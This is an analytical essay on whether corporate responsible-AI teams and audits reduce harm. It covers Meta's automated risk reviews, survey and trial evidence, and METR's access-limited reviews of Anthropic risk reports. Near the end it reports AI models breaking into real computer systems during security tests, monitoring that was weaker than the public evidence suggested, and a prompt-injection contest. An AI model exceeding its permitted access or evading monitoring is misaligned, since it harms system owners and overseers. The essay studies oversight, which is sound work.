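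Several current and former employees objected. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible". But Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, thought automation could reduce duplicated work, as long as people kept a check on it.

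Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the decisions its systems make without human review. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, went further. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. He said that people write rules in advance, for example about when a product must delete data, and software applies them. Anything the rules don't cover, or that the system flags, goes to a person.

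The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. They differ over how well a questionnaire can separate low-risk changes from dangerous ones. Software can probably apply a rule about deleting data more reliably than a busy reviewer, and a company that changes its apps constantly will have thousands of trivial changes to assess. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people, and Sherman confirmed that youth protection and AI governance would be among the first. Those areas also include low-risk changes, such as a new button colour in a teenager's account.

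Even a small error rate could let many serious changes through. Suppose a company assesses 10,000 changes a year and automates 9,000 of the assessments. If 1% of the automated cases are serious, 90 serious changes are released without human review. An audit of a random 5% of automated decisions would probably include only four or five of them. The company could do better by auditing the areas where mistakes are most harmful, or by checking for answers that don't match the product. Meta gave no error rate in its replies, so outsiders can't tell whether its audits are good enough.

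The reviewers lost authority to the product teams, even if every automated decision is correct. Before the change, a launch had to wait for the reviewers. Now they mostly see the projects that the software or the product team sends them. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, described the aim as "empowering product teams".

The law seems to have protected some reviews more than others. Meta announced internally that its headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and user data in the European Union, which has strict rules for online platforms. In the United States, employees said Meta's 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to review products for privacy, but the company still planned to automate most of the reviews.

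In 2026 Meta tried a much broader form of automation. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) reports that employees had also rebelled against the plan. Meta is evidently willing to retreat when automation underperforms. But the plan covered the workforce in general, and risk reviews are different because managers soon notice when an agent leaves work unfinished but may never notice that a review missed something.

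### What gives a team power

When a launch requires a reviewer's sign-off, the product manager has to persuade the reviewer to allow it, whereas an adviser has to persuade the manager to delay it. This is the clearest difference between the boards in health and finance and the ethics staff who could only measure problems. It gives some support to the conditional view, but those boards also had more regulation and experience behind them, so the required sign-off may not be the only reason for their influence.

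Requiring a team's sign-off can still fail if the people who give it use poor judgment. Meta's chief ethicist, for example, was among those who approved the rules that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Managers can also choose agreeable reviewers or, as in Meta's new process, send them fewer cases.

Rakova and colleagues raised the problem of authority with 13 small groups in a workshop at a machine-learning conference. Several groups recommended giving people at many levels, from oversight committees to investors and board members, a veto that nobody could overrule. They wanted companies to ask first whether to build a system at all, and to stop if the answer was no.

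The workshop's attendees were already interested in responsible AI, and none of them had to run a company under such a rule. If five people each had a veto, and each wrongly objected to 5% of sound products, together they would block about 23% of sound products, assuming their mistakes were independent. A more practical rule might let a senior executive overrule the reviewers, but only by giving written reasons. The executive would then be personally responsible for the decision, and investigators could read the reasons if something went wrong.

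Any such arrangement requires access to senior leaders. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. Ahlawat and colleagues found that sympathetic executives could get a safeguard into a release over the objections of the product's leaders. But access guarantees only a hearing. In 2024, Meta staff failed to win approval for letting parents turn off its chatbots, even though the company's top leaders seem to have heard their case.

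Responsible-AI teams also need money to do their work. If a speech tool works badly for some accents, someone has to pay for new recordings and for people to label them. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff without their own funds sometimes had to ask the product group to pay from its project budget. The group under review could then prevent an awkward finding by saying it had no money left. A separate budget solves that problem, but it is probably the easiest of these protections to take away, since a company can cut it every year without changing any policy.

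Legal duties are harder for a company to drop. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, staff often won support by citing current or upcoming laws, which worked especially well in companies with strong legal departments. Customer demand also helped. Some teams got support for work on explaining their AI's decisions only after customers asked for it.

How much a law helps depends on what regulators notice. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the firm aimed to be "the second least" compliant in its industry with AI safety rules. The engineer reasoned that regulators would go after the worst offender and that the company would lose customers if it were the safest. If most companies reasoned this way, the standard could stay low across the industry, and a reviewer who cited the law would win only the arguments about the most obvious violations.

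Employees who object also need protection, because someone who expects to lose their job for using a veto is unlikely to use it. The workshop groups recommended whistleblower protection so that individual employees could help stop a harmful system. Some researchers cited by Deng and colleagues want employees to be able to take a concern outside the company when internal channels fail, though it isn't clear which outside organisations could support them. Such protection makes it more likely that someone with the power to stop a launch will hear about a problem in time, but it doesn't give the employee that power.

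## Whether the teams reduce harm

A team can have the power to stop a launch and still prevent little harm, for instance if it spends its time on safe products and gives a dangerous one only a light review. Counting the people who get hurt would measure a team's effect directly, but most researchers have measured something easier. With Copilot Health, they could count Microsoft's reviews, test whether its engineers had become better at spotting missing facts, or ask its managers whether the programme was worth the money. These measures would not show whether fewer people with a blood clot in the calf had put off seeing a doctor.

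Very little research measures harm to people. None of the main surveys and trials compares the harm people suffered with and without a responsible-AI team, and Deng and colleagues found few controlled experiments of any kind in the research they reviewed.

### What companies do

Companies' responsible-AI activity is the easiest thing to count, and it is rising quickly. In a 2025 survey by BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review, 85% of 1,221 respondents said their organisation was putting a responsible-AI programme in place, up from 52% in 2022. The share with a fully mature programme grew much less, from 16% to 25%. Many companies had begun with policies and basic training, but their testing was often underdeveloped or missing.

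Most of the programmes were also young. Nearly a third were less than a year old, and another 40% were one to three years old. According to Stackpole's *New report documents the business benefits of 'responsible AI'*, companies in the 2022 survey took three years on average to begin seeing business benefits. By that measure, most programmes hadn't yet had time to achieve much.

For *Responsible AI Management*, Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz asked US companies in 2023 which of 14 responsible-AI activities they carried out. Nearly all (94%) tracked new laws that could affect their use of AI, and 69% had identified the main ways their AI might harm customers. Only 19% considered responsible AI when they evaluated employees, and only 25% measured how well they were doing at it. The rest would have trouble knowing whether their programmes had reduced harm.

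Hirsch and colleagues at Ohio State University got only 75 usable responses to this survey, although the IAPP, an association for privacy specialists, emailed it to 35,000 people and other groups also sent it out. The technology company Cisco paid for the work. The researchers warn that companies with better programmes may have been more likely to answer. Even so, 63% of respondents described their company's approach to ethical judgements about AI as "ad hoc".

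BCG's *Are You Overestimating Your Responsible AI Maturity* found that 55% of the organisations surveyed overestimated how mature their responsible-AI programmes were.

### Whether staff notice more harms

Good procedures don't always change what employees do. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) began the research for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* at a technology organisation whose meetings they attended in 2023. Its governance team wrote templates, trained data scientists and coached them in person, but the data scientists did as little as they could. One skipped the parts of a template on fairness. Another team filled in its assessment forms after the work was over, to show clients that it had complied, and a count of completed forms would still have included them.

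Researchers have since tested tools that might get developers to take the task more seriously. *Farsight* (2024) describes one that runs alongside the program where a developer writes instructions for an AI model. It displays the news reports most similar to those instructions from the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. An AI model then lists people who might use the product and people it could hurt. For software that detects toxic comments, the model sometimes listed employers screening job applicants, a use few of the developers had expected.

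In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned 42 Google employees to three groups of 14. Each person first had ten minutes to list the harms that a tool for shortening emails could cause. For practice on the toxicity detector, one group then used the full version of Farsight, another used a simpler version, and the third used a written guide that combined existing advice from Microsoft and others. Finally, everyone listed the possible harms of an article summariser without any help. The group that had used the full version listed an average of 2.4 more harms per person than at the start, and the group that had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The average for the written-guide group barely changed.

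A longer list of harms isn't necessarily better, since anyone can add unlikely ones. Seven specialists therefore rated how likely and how severe each harm was, without knowing which tool its author had used. The average ratings didn't change significantly in any group. But the specialists hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one participant wrote that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and three specialists rated the likelihood of this at 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. Because the specialists disagreed so much, the trial can't show whether the extra harms were worth worrying about.

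*Farsight* also reports that several participants wanted help fixing the harms, which the tool didn't offer. One felt anxious after learning about misuses they could do little to stop. Another thought people have an "empathy quota" and that warnings without remedies could use it up.

Nahar and colleagues had observed data scientists who saw no connection between responsible AI and their own work, and they built a system to try to reach developers with the same view. It writes short "sticky stories" about surprising and severe harms that a developer's own product might cause. In their example, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing work on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside.

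In the trial, 29 participants examined their own projects for possible harms. They all did one task without stories. For the next task, they were randomly assigned either sticky stories or plainer stories written by an AI model. Time spent on the task rose from 5.4 minutes to 16.6 in the sticky-story group, and from 7.5 to 8.3 in the other group. The sticky-story group also added an average of 1.4 new categories of harm, compared with 0.3 in the other group.

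The sticky-story group named more than four times as many new categories, but it had named fewer at the start and so had more left to find. Over both tasks, its members named about 2.2 categories each, compared with about 1.5 in the other group, which is a much smaller but still worthwhile difference. The extra time may reflect careful thought, or, as the researchers acknowledge, it may come partly from confusion.

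Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 of the participants to ask whether they had changed anything at work. Nine replied. The six from the sticky-story group described practical steps, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or having experts check the data. The replies are encouraging, but people who had made changes were probably more likely to answer, and nobody checked the products.

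Both trials measured how many harms teams noticed, but neither followed a product far enough to measure how many were prevented, which could be a much smaller number. Suppose a tool leads a team to notice three extra harms in a product. If, to use invented rates, one in ten of these would have happened, the team tries to fix half of them, and two-thirds of the fixes work, the tool prevents one harm for every ten products. The team might also have found some of the same harms later without the tool.

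### What companies say they gain

Surveys of managers give a more favourable picture of the teams. In the Ohio State survey, everyone who answered the question about value said their company got at least some from its responsible-AI work, and nearly 40% said it got "a lot" or "a great deal". The published percentages are consistent only with a total of 48 answers, so the nearly 40% would be 19 people. Even respondents who described their company's programme as non-existent reported some value from it. Hirsch and colleagues say that these are subjective estimates and call for research on what the programmes actually achieve.

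The value was also mostly value to the company, such as better products, a better reputation and less legal risk. These benefits can come with less harm, but they don't have to. For example, a company might gain customers' trust by publishing a policy that changes nothing in the product.

The 2022 survey by BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review covered 1,093 people at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, by Mills, Singer and colleagues, reports that companies that put responsible AI ahead of expanding their use of AI had "nearly 30% fewer AI failures". Mills, BCG's chief AI ethics officer, gave VentureBeat a slightly different comparison, in which companies with both mature AI and a leading responsible-AI programme reported 30% fewer failures than companies with mature AI alone.

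The programmes may not have caused this difference. The companies reported their own failures, and the survey counted technical glitches as failures along with biased decisions and threats to safety. Only 16% of the companies, or about 175, had leading programmes, and fewer still would also have had mature AI. MIT Sloan Management Review discloses that BCG, which advises companies on responsible AI, sponsored the research.

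The error could run in either direction. Managers who are proud of a programme may forget its failures. But a good programme finds failures that a weak one would miss, which makes the good one look worse. Mills and colleagues point out that companies without a programme may not even know they have had a failure, so the true gap could be larger than 30%.

A harder problem is that the companies with teams differ from the others in many ways. This hypothetical example has 200 companies and a team that makes no difference at all:

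| | Companies with a team | Companies without a team |
|---|---|---|
| Well-funded companies that had a serious failure | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Struggling companies that had a serious failure | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All companies that had a serious failure | 14 of 100 (14%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Companies with a responsible-AI team have 46% fewer failures, but only because well-funded companies have fewer failures and are more likely to have a team. Researchers could correct for funding by comparing companies with similar budgets, but it is harder to correct for how careful the engineers are or how cautious the chief executive is.

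Failures can also influence the teams, a problem known as reverse causation. A lucky company may describe its programme as mature because nothing has gone wrong. Another may hire its first responsible-AI staff after a scandal, which would link having a team to having had more failures. The 2022 survey also found that organisations with a "box-checking approach" were more likely than the leaders to have AI failures (BCG, 2022). Box-ticking may lead to failures, or managers may start to call their programme box-ticking after a failure.

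In the survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024 and the same share did in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Among those that had incidents, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The share that rated their own response as "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%.

These last figures come from very few companies. The published percentages would fit 64 companies in the earlier round and 38 in the later one. If so, the number rating their response "excellent" fell from 18 to 7. A fall of ten percentage points between groups that small could easily be chance. The combined share of "good" and "excellent" ratings fell from 67% to 42%, which is less likely to be chance. But the companies may have become stricter in judging themselves, or the later group may have had harder incidents to handle.

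In the same survey, 25% of respondents said their responsible-AI policies had led to fewer incidents, up from 17%. The increase is partly because more companies had such policies. Among companies with policies, the share rose from about 22% to 28%. So few companies reported any incidents that it is also hard to see how a quarter of respondents could be confident their policies had reduced the number.

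### Why incident totals can't settle the matter

Public incident records don't rely on companies to assess themselves. The AI Incident Database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. If responsible-AI teams are becoming more common while incidents increase, one might conclude that the teams aren't working.

But people also used AI more in 2025, and the database doesn't count uses, so incidents per use could have risen or fallen. With 55% more incidents in total, the rate would have fallen by 22% if use doubled, but risen by about 30% if use grew by only 20%.

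Reporting is uneven too. Human editors check each submission, but Stanford HAI warns that the collection favours English-language media and prominent cases. If journalists covered 10% of incidents one year and 15% the next, the total would rise by half even if the number of incidents stayed the same. The editors also keep adding older cases, which may be why BCG puts the increase for 2025 at 51%.

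Another collection, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to search news sources in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. Both collections show a steep rise, but the difference between their totals suggests that the counts depend heavily on the method used.

Many incidents also have little to do with any responsible-AI team. In one example from Stanford HAI, criminals set up fake copies of the website of Joann Fabrics, a bankrupt American retailer, and took shoppers' money. A team at an AI company might have made the copying harder, but the criminals could have used other tools.

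It can be equally unclear whose team is to blame when an AI tool fails inside a company. According to BCG (2023), 55% of AI failures came from third-party tools. If one of these tools rejects good job applicants, the developer's team may have missed a fault, or the employer may have used the tool in a way the developer had warned against.

A single company's own records would avoid some of these problems, but serious incidents are usually too rare to show a trend quickly. Imagine a company that averages four serious incidents a year. If they occur independently and at a steady rate, they follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k incidents in a year is:

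P(k) = e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k!

This gives a chance of 1.8% for no incidents, 7.3% for one and 14.7% for two. The company therefore has about a 24% chance of two or fewer incidents in a year, even if nothing improves. A manager who hired a responsible-AI team in January and saw incidents fall from four to two by December would probably credit the team, but a drop at least that large would happen by luck in about one year out of four.

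To be reasonably sure after one year, the manager would have to see no incidents at all, but a team that halved the rate would have only a 14% chance of such a year. Over five years, the company would expect 20 incidents without the team and ten with it. A total of 12 or fewer would be fairly convincing, since it has only a 4% chance of occurring without an improvement and a 79% chance if the team halves the rate. However, few AI products stay the same for five years, and the number of people who use them also changes.

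Companies often hire a team after a bad year, which can also make the team look more effective than it is. If this company hired its team after a year with eight incidents, it would have a 95% chance of fewer than eight the next year even if the team did nothing, because eight was unusually high.

### Evidence from workplace diversity

Other corporate functions have been around long enough for better studies. *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined which corporate diversity measures were followed by more women and Black people in management. The study is useful here because Edelman had described diversity officers and anti-discrimination policies as structures that can impress a court without changing much.

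US law requires larger private employers to report the race and sex of their staff by type of job every year, so the researchers could measure results without relying on managers' opinions of the programmes. They combined these reports with a survey of what 708 workplaces had introduced and when, covering 1971 to 2002. They then compared each workplace with itself before and after a change, which removes the effect of fixed differences such as industry or location. They also adjusted for many things that change over time, including lawsuits, workforce size and the mix of people in top management.

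The broadest increases followed measures that made someone responsible for progress: affirmative-action plans (written targets with a person in charge of them), diversity committees and full-time diversity staff. Mentoring and networking programmes were followed by modest increases, and diversity training and judging managers on their diversity record by none. Training and the other programmes worked better in workplaces that had also put someone in charge.

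This counts against the broadest form of the symbolic view, since committees and special staff can come before real change. It also casts doubt on the approach of companies that started with policies and training, as many in the BCG survey had. In *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, a later study of more than 800 firms, Kalev and Dobbin found that "paper" policies often had adverse effects, while task forces were among the measures that worked well.

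The 2006 study also covers the closest parallel to a compliance office. The US government requires many of the companies that sell to it to write an affirmative-action plan and put a staff member in charge of it. The rules require this person to have "authority, resources, support of and access to top management", which is roughly what responsible-AI staff ask for. Kalev and colleagues found that some diversity programmes had stronger effects at companies under these rules.

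Earlier research suggests the government's own effort also mattered. Between 1966 and 1980, Black employment grew faster at companies with government contracts than at others. The advantage shrank in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration was cutting back regulation, even though many of the companies presumably still had their plans and compliance managers. This fits the conditional view, but other things changed then too.

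This evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment. A new chief executive might appoint a diversity manager and also personally promote more women, which would make the manager seem responsible for the promotions. The federal reports used a broad job category, so the study can't show whether anyone reached the top ranks. White women benefited most and Black men least. A responsible-AI team might likewise reduce harm for most users but do little for a smaller group.

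The comparison with AI is weak mainly because harm from AI is harder to measure. An employer can count its managers, and the law requires it to do so the same way every year. Nobody counts the people who delayed seeing a doctor because of a chatbot, and a company that replaces its model every few months is hardly testing the same product each year. Diversity staff also work on decisions inside the company, whereas most harm from AI happens to outsiders, whom the company may never hear from. The researchers had records from hundreds of workplaces, covering a median of 25 years each, but only a few companies build the most widely used AI models, and most responsible-AI programmes are under three years old.

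### Tests that could give an answer

Companies could learn much more without denying anyone a safety review. A company planning a stricter review could introduce it in stages, choosing at random which product groups go first. With 60 groups, it might start 20 in January, 20 in May and 20 in September. From January to April, researchers would compare the groups that had the new review with those still waiting. If a better model reached everyone in March, it would affect both sets of groups and wouldn't distort the comparison.

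The company would need a measure of harm that the review doesn't affect. Staff in the reviewed groups might report more incidents because they had learned to recognise them. The company would do better to sample answers from every product and have experts score them without knowing which groups had the new review. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the defect rate from 3% to 2%, it would need about 3,800 independent answers from groups with the review and the same number from groups without it. In practice it would need more, because answers from the same product tend to resemble each other. For a harm that falls from one answer in 100,000 to one in 200,000, it would need about 4.7 million from each, so this design suits common harms. The design would also underestimate the benefit if reviewed groups shared what they had learned with groups still waiting.

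Reviewers' judgement is easier to test. A company could take 100 past launches, 50 of which later led to a serious incident, and give new reviewers only the documents available at the time. If the reviewers objected to 40 of those 50 launches and ten of the others, their judgement would clearly be useful. If they objected to 40 of those 50 and 35 of the others, they would be objecting to most launches whether or not an incident followed. Giving the same documents to two panels would also show how much a decision depends on who is on the panel.

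Such a test has to leave out famous cases like Gemini's historical pictures, because reviewers would already know the outcome. It also can't show whether managers would have listened. But it avoids hindsight bias, which makes almost any warning look obvious once the harm has happened.

A record of near misses would help document harms that never reached anyone. The company could add it to the design history file that Raji and colleagues propose, noting who found each serious fault before launch, when they found it, and what the team did about it. The total alone would be ambiguous, since it could rise if reviewers improved or if engineers designed worse products.

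The record would be more informative if two teams examined the same product separately, because the overlap between their findings would give an estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total near 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five that both missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The true number missed is probably higher, because a subtle fault is likely to escape both teams.

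Random audits would cover products that nobody has complained about. A company could also use them as an experiment by giving a full review to a random 5% of the products that would normally get a light one, then comparing the harm caused by both groups over a year. If the fully reviewed products caused no less harm, the company could save the reviewers' time. If they caused much less, it would know that its sorting process was assigning too many products to light review.

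With 2,500 cases a year, 5% would be at most 125 products. If 4% of products normally had a serious incident, about five of the 125 would have one, and even halving that rate would be hard to distinguish from chance. Several companies could pool their results to get a larger sample, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a serious incident and let somebody else see their records.

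## What outsiders can verify

Companies publish some of their records, mostly in annual reports. Google published its latest report in February 2026, and Microsoft has published three. A reader who wants to judge a responsible-AI team would look for its staff and budget, the reviews it held, the launches it changed or stopped, defect rates before and after mitigation, incidents, and checks by outsiders.

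### What the annual reports contain

Microsoft's 2026 report touches on all of these, but gives many more figures for activity than for results:

| | What Microsoft publishes | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and budget | More than 80 employees helped rewrite the Standard, and over 3,000 engineers joined workshops on the risks of agents | The number of responsible-AI staff and what they cost |
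| Reviews | Yearly totals | How many reviews found a serious problem |
| Launches changed or refused | A few case studies | How many products reviewers changed, delayed or stopped |
| Defect rates | Phrases such as "only a very small number" | Rates with and without the safeguards |
| Incidents | More than 600 AI safety or security cases in 2025 | The products involved and the number of people harmed |
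| Outside checks | The number of outside testers | What the testers found |

Microsoft probably has many of the missing figures. It is developing internal software that combines test results, risk assessments and incident data so its leaders can follow trends. Its ASSERT tool also keeps versions of the test data and scoring methods, which Microsoft says lets auditors rerun a test and check the result. The company could therefore ask an outside group to repeat its tests of Copilot Cowork and publish the rates.

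The incident figures are hard to interpret. The cases that Microsoft classed as harm derived from AI would number about 80, but these could all be offensive pictures or all be instances of people receiving dangerous medical advice. According to a note at the back of the report, the data is noisy and readers should treat the percentages as "directional rather than precise measurements".

Outsiders test Microsoft's products. Over the year the company worked with ten firms that specialise in general AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes with expertise in severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. It also gives unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories that study AI safety and security. But the public cannot check the testers' results.

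Google also reports activity, but it has published its reasoning on the safety of Gemini 3 as well. Critics can dispute that reasoning, unlike a count of testing firms. But it is about catastrophic risks, so it doesn't show how often Gemini gives bad medical advice, for example about a sore calf.

Reports would be easier to compare if companies answered the same questions. More than 50 organisations have pledged to use the new version of the Hiroshima questionnaire, which Microsoft answered in 2025. The questionnaire is voluntary, so a company with something to hide can decline to answer it.

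### Scores and shared tests

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. According to Stanford HAI, the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release. A reader would most need information about those effects to judge whether harm is falling.

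The average may have fallen because companies became more secretive, but it can also fall when less open companies join the group or when the index's criteria become harder to meet. The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could score highly by thoroughly describing a harmful product.

Almost all leading developers publish their results on shared tests of ability, such as the programming test SWE-bench, but Stanford HAI found that they seldom publish results on responsible-AI benchmarks. A school choosing between two chatbots might therefore find it easier to compare how well they write software than how often they produce abusive text.

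Developers run safety tests, but often with their own prompts and scoring rules. If one company reports a defect rate of 1% and another reports 3%, the first may have used easier prompts. Shared benchmarks would reduce this problem, and Microsoft has already added public benchmarks on AI companionship, hazardous content and the fair representation of people to its internal testing platform. Publishing the scores would take little extra work. The main drawback is that developers could tune their models to a well-known benchmark, so that the scores overstate how safe the products are.

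### What an audit can test

An outside auditor could test whether a process exists, whether staff followed it, or whether it reduced harm. For Copilot Health, these would be very different jobs:

- **Whether the process exists:** The auditor reads the rule that sends health products to a sensitive-use review and confirms that the company has people to carry it out.
- **Whether staff followed it:** The auditor picks past launches at random and looks for dated records of each review.
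- **Whether it reduced harm:** The auditor runs new conversations through the chatbot with and without the changes that reviewers asked for. Clinicians then score the answers without knowing which version produced them.

A check of the records is much more convincing when the launches are selected at random. If 60 randomly chosen launches all have proper records, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% for the share of all launches that skipped a step. For a company with 2,500 launches a year, that could still be 125 products. Checking 300 launches with the same result would lower the limit to 1%, or 25 products. These limits don't hold if the company chooses which launches the auditor sees.

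A company can also keep perfect records of useless reviews, since a reviewer can sign every form on time without objecting to anything. Testing a product for harm avoids this problem but requires a definition of the harm, a reliable way to score it and access to an earlier version. Auditors therefore have a practical reason to rely on documents, as the assessor of Google's privacy programme did in Waldman's example.

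Microsoft lists Copilot Health among its products certified under ISO 42001. That standard covers management systems, so the certificate is evidence about the company's process, not about harm. Stanford HAI reports that 36% of organisations in the AI Index survey named the standard as an influence on their responsible-AI practices.

The European Union's AI Act has begun to produce public documents. Microsoft's image model MAI-Image-1 counts as a general-purpose model under the Act, so the company published a model card and a summary of the training data, following the code of practice that accompanies the law. Anyone can check that these documents exist, and an expert can look for gaps in them, but they don't show that the model became safer. Microsoft says that the Act is moving into enforcement but that companies are still unsure about its interpretation and timing.

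MLCommons's assurance programme would turn benchmark scores into reliability labels that customers could use when choosing a product. The labels would provide some evidence of how a product behaves, but they couldn't show whether a responsible-AI team's work had made it more reliable.

### The White House accord

In the United States, outside audits of the largest AI developers are about to begin under a voluntary agreement. President Trump and six companies signed the agreement on 29 September 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

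The accord had no dates until the task force met the companies on 3 December. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), the six have until 31 December to set up their own teams for monitoring model safety and to bring in outside auditors for the same job. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set a January date for reviews by their boards, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

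None of this is compulsory. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". Faisal notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

The companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor could start work without knowing what counts as a pass. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may want the contract renewed. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under detailed accounting rules and can lose their licences.

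In January, outsiders should be able to check whether the six companies have the promised teams and auditors. Google already has several safety groups, so the promised team may not change much there. An auditor could add more if the contract allows it to choose which records to examine, test the models directly and publish unfavourable findings.

Microsoft isn't one of the six, and the accord's wording is about models. Copilot Cowork runs on models from Anthropic, so Anthropic's auditor might test the model inside it. That audit probably wouldn't cover the email previews and permission limits that Microsoft added, even though much of Cowork's safety depends on them.

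### What a reviewer with inside access can add

Anthropic has let reviewers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, see material that it keeps from the public. METR works on frontier safety, not on ordinary consumer products, but its reviews are a good test of how much an outsider can learn from withheld evidence.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that found a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version for METR. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report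 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report could have criticised its logic but couldn't have discovered this. If, as the reviewers explained, the risk is low only because models are limited, it will rise as they improve.

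Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could remove any passage or block publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. Even so, a reviewer who knows that a company can block publication might write more gently from the start.

The terms have since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

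METR published two more reviews on 5 November, both about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive unpublished data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

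The companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of this arrangement. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the removal, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing but can't check the reasoning. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

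Any audit could adopt disclosure rules like these with little effort. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated whether the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, it promised to update its review if the final public version differed in ways that affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a company could publish a different document from the one that was approved.

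Preparing material for outside reviewers can help a company find incidents it missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

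In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account, arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

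Gyges is right about METR's authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but METR is not a regulator and can't order Anthropic to do anything. Gyges's charge that METR is too close to the company is harder to assess. It came in September, before METR published sharp criticism of the risk report and disclosed how much evidence Anthropic had removed. A reviewer that only wanted to please the company would have done neither, although readers can't know what METR might have missed or chosen not to pursue.

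### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible reason to withhold details of how a company uses AI to speed up its research, but it would be a poor reason to withhold the number of launches that reviewers refused, because that figure is unlikely to help a competitor build a better model.

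Security is another reason to withhold details. If Microsoft described the hidden instructions that still get past Cowork's defences, attackers would use them. But it could publish only how often such attacks succeed, or describe them once it had fixed the fault. Sometimes it can release the attacks themselves. Microsoft ran a contest in which more than 800 people tried to trick a simulated email assistant, then published their 200,000 attack prompts for researchers.

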